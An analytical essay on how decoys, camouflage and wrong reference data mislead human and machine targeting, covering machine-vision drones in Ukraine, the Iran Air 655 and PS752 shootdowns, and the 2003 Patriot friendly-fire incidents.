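Decoys can make an air force's results appear to improve. They stand still where the attacker can see them, so they are often easier to hit than real tanks. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of attacks on real tanks succeed and 90 percent of attacks on decoys do, and that evaluators later recognise one in five of the decoys hit. They would then count 72 percent of the attacks on decoys as successful attacks on tanks, compared with 40 percent of the attacks on real tanks.

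| Share of attacks aimed at decoys | Attacks that hit a real tank | Attacks scored as hitting a tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 75% | 10% | 64% |

Let *q* be the share of attacks aimed at decoys, *h* the hit rate against real tanks, *g* the hit rate against decoys and *k* the share of decoy hits that evaluators recognise. The true success rate is (1 − *q*) × *h*, while the measured rate is

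(1 − *q*) × *h* + *q* × *g* × (1 − *k*).

Each added decoy raises the measured rate as long as *g* × (1 − *k*) is greater than *h*. In the example, adding decoys lowers the measured rate only if evaluators recognise more than five out of nine of them. If evaluators recognise fewer, a commander who judges tactics by the strike reports will favour the tactics that find the most decoys.

The same error can enter a machine's training data. If engineers label footage of successful strikes "tank" and train a recogniser on it, the recogniser will learn to classify decoys as tanks. A test set drawn from the same footage won't reveal the problem, because it contains the same wrong labels.

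Claimed kills can be checked against the enemy's total stock, which decoys cannot easily distort. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American officers assigned to support Ukraine, applies this check to the Patriot air defence system. In May 2025 Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. By October Ukraine had received only seven batteries, and it was still using them. The officers attribute the difference to decoys, but the totals are also consistent with propaganda or with counting each destroyed radar or launcher as a whole system.

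### Decoys at the Ukrainian front

By August 2022, wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to an anonymous Ukrainian official cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with wooden decoys resembling HIMARS*. Since then, both sides have made thousands of decoys. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes a plywood model of the M777 howitzer that two people can assemble in three minutes without tools. Crews add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets to make the position convincing. The decoys at one brigade fooled a visiting Ukrainian commander, who asked who had ordered the artillery to deploy there.

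Russia also uses decoys in the air. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the BBC that about half of the drones in recent Russian raids were cheap imitations, which look the same on radar as the Shahed attack drones they accompany. Anokhin (2026) gives a somewhat lower share in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*: 2,066 of the 5,131 drones launched that month, or about 40 percent, were decoys. At that rate, a defender who fires at every Shahed-like track fires about two in five shots at decoys.

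Russian troops now use some ground decoys that are meant to fool software. In November, Miller (2026) reported in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russian troops had placed mannequins in trenches. In early December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. A drone or operator that picks the most obvious target will choose the dummy.

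### What is known about machine vision in the field

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that the ministry wants such technology in every front-line drone. The most common form is last-mile targeting, in which a pilot selects an object on the screen and the software steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Finding the object is a different task, and published figures for the two tasks are easy to confuse.

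The high success rates in both of these sources are for steering a drone to a target that a person has usually already chosen. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the founder of a Ukrainian company that makes vision modules reports a rise from 20 to 80 percent in a single brigade, a result the article calls preliminary.

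The best-known figure for finding targets is much lower. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in an interview that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged" (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, also carried by Air Force Times). He thought it worked well in large offensives, where vehicles have to leave cover.

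The high and low figures can both be right. If software found 45 of every 100 vehicles and 75 percent of attacks on those 45 succeeded, drones working alone would hit about 34 of the 100.

Matviyuk had little reason to understate what his industry can do, although a modest view of automation suits his company's product, which leaves the final decision to an operator. He did not say how anyone measured the figure, and nobody appears to have published a trial or an independent count that tests it. Such a count would be hard to make in the field because Ukrainians can list the vehicles that an operator spotted and the software missed, but only the Russians know how many escaped both. If many did, the true share is even lower.

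Outside observers have mostly had to rely on combat footage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a drone that dives into its target, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Footage showed Lancets hitting some guns and rocket launchers but none attacking camouflaged targets. The footage is suggestive, but armies choose which videos to release, so observers can't calculate a success rate from it.

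The same analysis quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". He said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. According to the CSIS interviews, the average recognition range in combat was one kilometre. Different cameras or salesmanship may explain the gap. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told The Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI drones. She also said that the models can distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. A model with only broad classes such as "tank" has no separate class for plywood decoys.

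In late spring 2026, Russian troops began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes to confuse machine-vision software. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck unlike the images used to train the classifier, though a person can still recognize it easily. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes this vulnerability to models that rely on a few very specific features. A Ukrainian regimental commander dismissed the idea, saying "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos" in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026).

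Neither man offered data, and they may have been thinking of different stages of an attack. Stripes make a truck more conspicuous to a pilot watching the screen. They could protect it only when software searches alone or decides what to show a pilot supervising several drones.

### What a decoy has to draw

If a decoy costs *c* and has a probability *p* of drawing a weapon that costs *W*, it pays for itself on average when *p* is greater than *c* / *W*. The BBC's sources put a plywood howitzer at $500 to $600 and a Lancet at about $35,000. At $600 each, the howitzers break even if one in 58 (1.7 percent) draws a Lancet. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* puts the cost of a decoy that attracts one of those missiles at up to $25,000, so at the top prices one success in 160 is enough.

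These prices come from decoy makers and the Ukrainian air force, who both like to make decoys look like a good bargain, and they don't account for the soldiers who have to set up the position under enemy drones. But even if a plywood howitzer really cost ten times as much, a success rate of 17 percent would be enough to recover the cost.

Success rates are less certain than prices. Pavlo Narozhnyi, whose charity supplies the decoy howitzers, said in Mezha's *Plywood artillery* that about a hundred models had drawn Lancets "in the hundreds", but that an exact count was impossible. One model, nicknamed Tolya, survived 14 Lancets in the BBC's account and 16 in Mezha's. Tolya is famous because it did so well, and a charity raising money has no reason to publicise the decoys that nobody attacked. Still, even if only two Lancets hit the hundred models, those two cost more than all the models together.

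Decoys save less money when the weapons they draw are cheaper. RFE/RL reports that the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks, costs $6,000. A $600 decoy would have to draw a Hornet once in every ten attempts to pay for itself. If it drew a $500 drone instead, one hit would not cover its price. The decoy might still be worth having, because a drone that hits it can't hit a real gun.

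Firing at a probable decoy can also be sensible. If destroying a real target is worth ten times the cost of the weapon, an attack is worthwhile as long as more than one in ten such objects is real. A hit on a decoy is therefore not always a failure of recognition, because the crew may have known the odds and accepted them.

### Better sensors, second looks and retraining

The obvious way to detect a painted truck or a plywood gun is to add another kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, because paint does not hide a hot engine and plywood does not give off an engine's heat. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst at the British defence institute said the effect of the stripes depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces heat.

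Decoy makers have adapted to the sensors, though. According to the BBC, one Russian firm sells devices that imitate engine heat, soldiers' radio traffic and radar echoes, and Russian volunteers wrap mannequins in heating wire. Radio deception may need no special equipment. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task at a Ukrainian command post in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because the Russians were listening. Extra sensors still help, because a decoy that must look right, give off heat and return the correct radar echo costs more and takes longer to make. But once a single decoy can fool all the sensors, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

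A second look often exposes a decoy. The Modern War Institute article describes a typical case in which Russian bloggers study a strike video and notice wooden missiles and the wrong generator. By then the weapon has been used, and the real battery has had time to fire or move. Looking again before the strike would avoid wasting the weapon, but it gives a mobile target time to leave. Jamming and air defences also make it risky to send anything better than cheap drones with poor video. Both sides therefore rely on these drones, and a decoy only has to look right from a distance.

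Retraining is the remedy specific to machine vision. According to the CSIS study, AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only with continuous updates from the battlefield. Humphreys estimated that a classifier would need thousands of images of striped trucks to recognize them, after which the Russians could change the pattern. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified at least two patterns within days of the first photographs. These may have come from different units rather than from a response to the drones, but they show how quickly someone can paint a new one.

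Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a retrained model keeps its advantage. The evidence from decoys is mixed. Euromaidan Press' *UK sends Ukraine “Ikea-style” flat-packed decoys to mislead Russians*, citing The Times, reported in May 2025 that Russian surveillance could by then distinguish traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment, and that Britain was sending Ukraine a new flat-packed kind. But the decoy Tolya had been at the front for more than a year, and Russia kept sending Lancets at it long after the first had failed to destroy it.

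Engineers could instead train the recogniser to accept any truck, whatever its paint. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that they hold back because a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. The striped trucks share their roads with civilian traffic, so a recogniser loose enough to catch every new pattern would also flag more civilian vehicles.

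## Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752: two airliners taken for threats

Air defenders can mistake a harmless aircraft for an attacker even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176. Both airliners were on ordinary scheduled flights, and both radars apparently measured them correctly. The American crew matched a measurement to the wrong aircraft, and the Iranian crew was wrong about which way was north.

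### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The *Vincennes* carried the Aegis air defence system, then the US Navy's most advanced, which could track many aircraft at once and share the tracks with other ships. That morning the ship was in a gunfight with Iranian patrol boats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In local time, and with distances in nautical miles, the sequence was:

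- 10:17: The Airbus takes off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also uses. The ship's radar detects it 47 miles away.
- 10:20: A crew member reports a military IFF reply, and word spreads that the aircraft is an F-14 fighter.
- 10:21: Captain Will Rogers tells his commander that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away.
- 10:22: The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds his fire, because the ship has detected no fighter radar.
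- 10:23: Crew members report that the aircraft is descending towards the ship.
- 10:24: The *Vincennes* fires two missiles. They hit the Airbus eight miles away at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway and still climbing.

During those minutes one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment around the control room. The crew repeatedly radioed warnings, but the pilot did not answer. His silence was weak evidence of hostility, because some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14" and the others described an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed. Fogarty also thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers.

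### A military reply from the wrong aircraft

Flight 655's transponder sent a civil Mode 3 code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. This did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3 and sometimes followed civil air routes. A single reply in the military Mode 2, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, persuaded the crew that the aircraft was military. The Airbus could not have sent that reply, since the manufacturer had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2.

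The investigators traced the reply to the settings on one console. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner, his equipment opened a "gate" around it, a small area from which his indicator would accept IFF replies. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds as it flew towards the ship, but the gate did not move with it and stayed near Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered the ship's challenge. The supervisor would then have attributed that aircraft's genuine reply to the airliner.

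Radar engineers call the step that failed here data association, which means deciding which object a measurement belongs to. Nobody identified the parked aircraft, so this explanation is likely but unproven. But the main Aegis computer, which attached each reply to a track, recorded only Mode 3 code 6760 for Flight 655.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that the mistake was not critical. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An operator had given it a similar label as it crossed the coast. But an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew would have been more likely to accept that suggestion if they had not already settled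 on an F-14.

### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

An airliner that has just left Bandar Abbas should be climbing, while an attacker might well descend. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" in the decision to fire. But the tapes show a steady climb, and the crew of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing.

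Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, set the recorded altitudes beside those that the crew later remembered:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitudes that crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 miles | 7,000 feet | 8,000 to 9,000 feet |
| 20 miles | 10,000 feet | 9,000 and 10,500 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 feet |
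| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 and 10,000 feet |

The altitudes the ship's crew remembered are roughly right at first, then thousands of feet lower than the recorded ones. Fogarty traced the figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's fall into the sea, when it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Some of the crew had probably remembered a real reading but placed it at the wrong moment.

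That can explain what people remembered afterwards, but not what they reported before the missiles were fired. Most of those reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who broke in on the captain's voice circuit at every opportunity. The captain's air warfare officer passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

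Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had swapped range and altitude, or had called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. Someone who mistakes a range in miles for an altitude in thousands of feet will think an approaching aircraft is descending exactly 1,000 feet per mile. According to Crist, this was the rate of descent in the reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. Both details fit Fogarty's suggestion, but no recording of the circuit confirms it.

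### Track number 4474

Rogers offered another explanation, which Dotterway described based on interviews with him. Ships that shared tracks referred to each aircraft by a four-digit number. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* entered it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. The computer kept a single storage number for the airliner throughout, but the crew could not see it.

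Another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" According to him, an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which was true of the A-6.

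The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22, an operator at a fire control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft on that track was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft at 445 and 450 knots, although Flight 655 never exceeded 385 knots on the recordings. Fogarty's explanation, that the airliner was falling, accounts for the remembered altitude but not these speeds.

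Other evidence fits less well. The investigators found that altitudes reported on the captain's circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, most of a minute after it had passed the 20-mile point, though one operator said he had reported a descent earlier on another circuit. Anyone who read the A-6's data would also have had to overlook a range of 110 miles. The operator who selected track 4474 left no published account of what he saw or whether he told anyone.

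Dotterway's statistical evidence for a second aircraft is weaker than the match in speeds. She split 18 recollections into those close to the recorded climb and those far from it, and the second group formed a descending line. But sorting recollections by how far they are from a climb can produce such a line even if everyone was misremembering a single aircraft.

Fogarty had concluded that there was no track crossover, because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. This does not rule out Rogers's version, in which 4474 referred to two aircraft at different times. A later article, *The Vicennes incident*, calls the mix-up "one possible explanation", while Cox's Navy historical account, *The Fog of War* (2018), presents it as fact. The evidence shows that 4474 was reassigned and that one operator looked up the A-6. It is still only a hypothesis that the A-6's descent was reported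 to the captain as the airliner's.

### Stress, displays and blame

Fogarty's main explanation was psychological. Navy medical specialists told him that stress and fixation on a task could lead people to distort data unknowingly to fit a scenario they already believe, which they called "scenario fulfillment". He found no negligence by the crew and recommended no discipline. Crist wanted to censure the air warfare officer for not checking the reports, but Crowe opposed this and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

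Fogarty also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But the officers in command worked mainly from four large screens that could not show altitude. To find it, someone had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small display, then check again later to see whether the aircraft was climbing. An operator had typed the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen, so the crew's guess was easier to see than the measurement that contradicted it.

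Some of this criticism came from Navy officers. Crowe found that a commander had to keep shifting his attention between displays, and he recommended putting the vital data on the large screens and looking for a way to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Dotterway argued that stress had mattered less than the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart.

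These explanations are compatible, since the crew might have noticed the climb if they had been calmer or, even while frightened, if their display had been better. But the design faults deserved more weight than they got in an explanation based mainly on stress, because a navy can redesign a display but can't guarantee that its crews will stay calm in a gunfight.

### A radar that had lost north

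Early on 8 January 2020, Iran launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences waited for a counterattack. Near Tehran's international airport, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had deployed a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and missiles. According to Iran's investigators, the crew moved the vehicle without realigning its direction system with north. *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of a later Canadian government report, notes that, by Iran's account, the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify targets and get approval to fire.

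The Ukrainian Boeing 737 was late, like the Iranian Airbus. FlightGlobal reported that the Boeing began its take-off roll at 06:11, about four minutes after the missile unit changed mode and became operational. The operator detected the plane just before 06:14 and launched the first of two missiles within about a minute.

Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 put the bearing error at 107 degrees. The operator saw a target to the west-southwest, at a bearing of 250 degrees, heading north-east on a course of 52 degrees. Janes, the defence publisher, noticed that a map in the same report gave the course as 56 degrees. Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave the bearing error as 105 degrees. These differences of a few degrees would not have changed how the target looked to the operator.

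An error of this kind rotates the whole radar picture around the vehicle. Suppose an airport lies 20 kilometres south of a radar whose north mark is wrong by 90 degrees, so the radar displays south as west and north as east. An airliner takes off and flies north.

| Distance flown | Real distance from the airport | Displayed distance from the airport | Distance from the radar, real and displayed |
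|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 km | 28 km | 20 km |
| 5 km | 5 km | 25 km | 15 km |
| 10 km | 10 km | 22 km | 10 km |

The airliner is leaving the airport, but the operator's map shows it approaching the airport from the west. The displayed speed and distance from the radar are correct throughout.

The Iranian figures follow the same pattern. Subtracting 107 degrees from the displayed values puts the target at a bearing of 143 degrees, in the south-east, on a north-westerly course of 305 degrees. This is where a departure from the airport would have been. (The agreement shows that the account is consistent, not that it is true, since an investigator could have calculated one set of figures from the other.)

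The subtraction also shows that in both the real and the displayed picture, the aircraft was flying within about 18 degrees of a direct course towards the missile unit. The aircraft appeared to be getting closer because it really was. The misalignment hid the innocent explanation, which was that the aircraft had just taken off from the airport.

### Iran's final report and Canada's objections

Iran's investigators concluded that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat because of the misalignment, then fired without the required approval from his superiors. They also defended the decision to keep Tehran's airspace open. The authorities had rated the risk as low, removed traffic from some western routes and required military approval for every departure. The military had received Flight 752's flight plan, and a civil-military coordination centre was receiving civil radar data. The investigators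 treated the military's conduct as outside their scope because they were following the international rules for civil air safety investigations, which are not meant to assign blame.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, objected in two reviews. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, gave the view of Canada's Transportation Safety Board. They called the misalignment "a plausible explanation" but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's report did not explain how the misalignment happened, what checks the crew made, how well the operator was trained or why the required communication with his command had failed. They also disputed that the rules excluded military activities.

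A team of Canadian officials with access to classified intelligence then published the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). They judged the misalignment likely and consistent with the weapon's specifications, but argued that it should not have been enough to cause a shootdown. They knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, and they found no sign that the attack was premeditated, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*.

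So the two governments largely agree about what happened at the launcher but disagree about how much responsibility lies higher in the chain of command. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, argues that the error would have shifted the direction of every target in the same way. According to its key findings, the unit's commanders should therefore have noticed the error, and earlier departures had very likely given them chances to. Eight airliners had left Tehran between Iran's attack and Flight 752's departure. This objection is strong if the crew reported those flights to its command, but weaker if the unit's radar picture was not in use until the unit became operational at 06:07. Iran has not published enough to settle the point.

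Canada's criticism of Iran for leaving its airspace open holds regardless of the misalignment. Only Iran's military knew that missile crews on high alert were beside the airport, and Iran issued no warning to airlines until after the shootdown. Military approval before take-off could prevent an accident only if the missile crews learned which flights had been approved. Iran has given no evidence that the flight plan or the civil radar data reached the crew that fired.

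Both governments had a stake in the findings. Iran was investigating a shootdown by its own forces, while Canada was preparing to demand reparations and relied partly on intelligence that readers can't check. The misalignment is the best available explanation, and Canada's investigation, which was hostile and had its own intelligence, did not refute it. But only Iran has had full access to the evidence and witnesses.

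### Sound measurements with a wrong reference

An operator can use a measurement only when it is attached to a reference. An IFF reply has to be matched to an aircraft, an altitude to a track, and a bearing to a north mark. In these two shootdowns the measurements were probably sound. The Mode 2 code was real, and so was the A-6's descent if Rogers is right. The Tor's radar correctly tracked an aircraft flying towards it.

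A wrong reference is hard to notice because the data still look clean. Random errors make the target jump about, which an operator can see. Averaging 100 independent bearings that are each off by about one degree at random reduces the error to about a tenth of a degree, but if the north mark is wrong by 105 degrees, the average is still wrong by 105 degrees. A confidence figure based on the scatter will nevertheless be very high. Better radar would have measured the position more precisely but still shown the Iranian operator the target in the wrong direction.

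To find such an error, a crew has to compare its picture with something that does not share the reference. At Tehran this could have been a runway in a known position, an earlier airliner or the civil radar. On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis computer had a separate record of the IFF replies and altitudes, but the crew checked with one another instead. Three others supported the coordinator's report of a descent, though Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

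### How expectation settled the reading

Both crews had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. During a sea battle in April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield. In 2020, the Iranian crew was waiting for American retaliation, which Iran's authorities thought would come from the west. The rotated radar picture showed an aircraft arriving from roughly that direction.

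Experience in the Gulf may have made the danger seem greater than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American warships challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. The ships challenged only aircraft that worried them, but a crew that judged by those encounters would think that almost any aircraft worth challenging was military. Airliners were in fact common in the region, where at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in a single week that July.

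By Bayes' rule, a crew that expects an attack should be readier to believe that an aircraft is hostile. But the expectation becomes a source of error when it also changes what the crew thinks it has measured. Suppose that a crew puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent. It believes that an attacker is ten times as likely to descend as to climb, and that the reverse is true of an airliner. If the crew correctly reads a climb, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 9 percent. If its expectation leads it to misread the climb as a descent, the estimate rises to 91 percent. The crew has then counted its expectation twice, first as the prior probability and again in a measurement that it mistakes for independent evidence.

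Allied gunners made a similar mistake at Gela, Sicily, in July 1943, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article published after the *Vincennes* shootdown. The gunners, on ships and ashore, had faced two days of German air raids when 144 American transport aircraft arrived at night with paratroopers. The aircraft flew along an agreed corridor and showed the right recognition lights, but the gunners shot down 23 of them. Some gunners took the parachutes for mines. The article concluded that under stress the gunners "saw what they expected to see", and that they would probably have fired even if every unit had received the warning about the flight.

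David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged that it was no threat. His ship had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft's course would not bring it close to the *Sides*, which made the judgment easier for him than for Rogers, whose ship lay directly ahead of the airliner. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had better information.

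## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Carlson trusted another ship's equipment over his own judgment, and by 2003 the US Army was training its Patriot air defence crews to trust their equipment in much the same way. During the invasion of Iraq that spring, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. The published findings on these incidents do not mention Iraqi deception.

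A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with about three operators. Its software sorts tracks into classes, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies tracks, sends IFF challenges and recommends targets, but an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole process itself.

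The Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, noted that they were not assigned to shoot at aircraft. Both shootdowns therefore began when the system and its crew mistook an aircraft for a missile.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem, their base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just started its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

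The RAF's Board of Inquiry, which had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, concluded that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Early reports had put some of the blame on the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said the Tornado had reportedly missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

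The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile also contributed to the shootdown. The definition was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met it as soon as the aircraft began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply. Ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The navigator later checked the switches at the right times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger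 a cockpit warning. The switches showed only what the navigator had selected, not whether the transponder was transmitting, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for flying home with a failed transponder.

All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a factor because they made the accident more likely. They may have made little difference that night, though, since a transponder without power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

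The codes were probably missing because the battery was poorly connected. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so it contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew the two were flying as a pair would have had good evidence that ZG710 was friendly.

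The sources differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF inquiry gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study by an engineering psychologist, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes, but that runs from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, so it includes the missile's flight. The inquiry's figure is the best supported because the inquiry worked from the recorder and the witnesses. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

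In that minute, the crew had little to check the symbol against. The software had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track as a missile, so anyone who took the missing reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that the IFF failure had led the system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and was not negligent. But a dead transponder should only have left the Tornado classified as an unknown aircraft. The system classified it as a missile because the definition of a missile was loose enough to include it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*,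 an MIT thesis on the case, argues more generally that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between components and can happen even when no component has failed.

### The F-16

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the same type of weapon that Iraq was wrongly thought to have fired in the previous night's friendly fire incident. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

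The Defense Science Board wrote that the pilot had believed the battery was an enemy missile site. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot had done the right thing, since he probably knew that some missile radar was tracking him but not whose it was. A radar lock is a fair sign of an enemy when only enemies aim at you, but over Iraq the Patriots' false alarms had made that signal less reliable. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that Patriot radars had locked on to "more than a few" allied crews. Some manoeuvred violently and called the radar planes to get the battery to break its lock.

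### The F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot missile hit one of them near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary of findings that Central Command took more than 20 months to publish. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre then ordered a launch.

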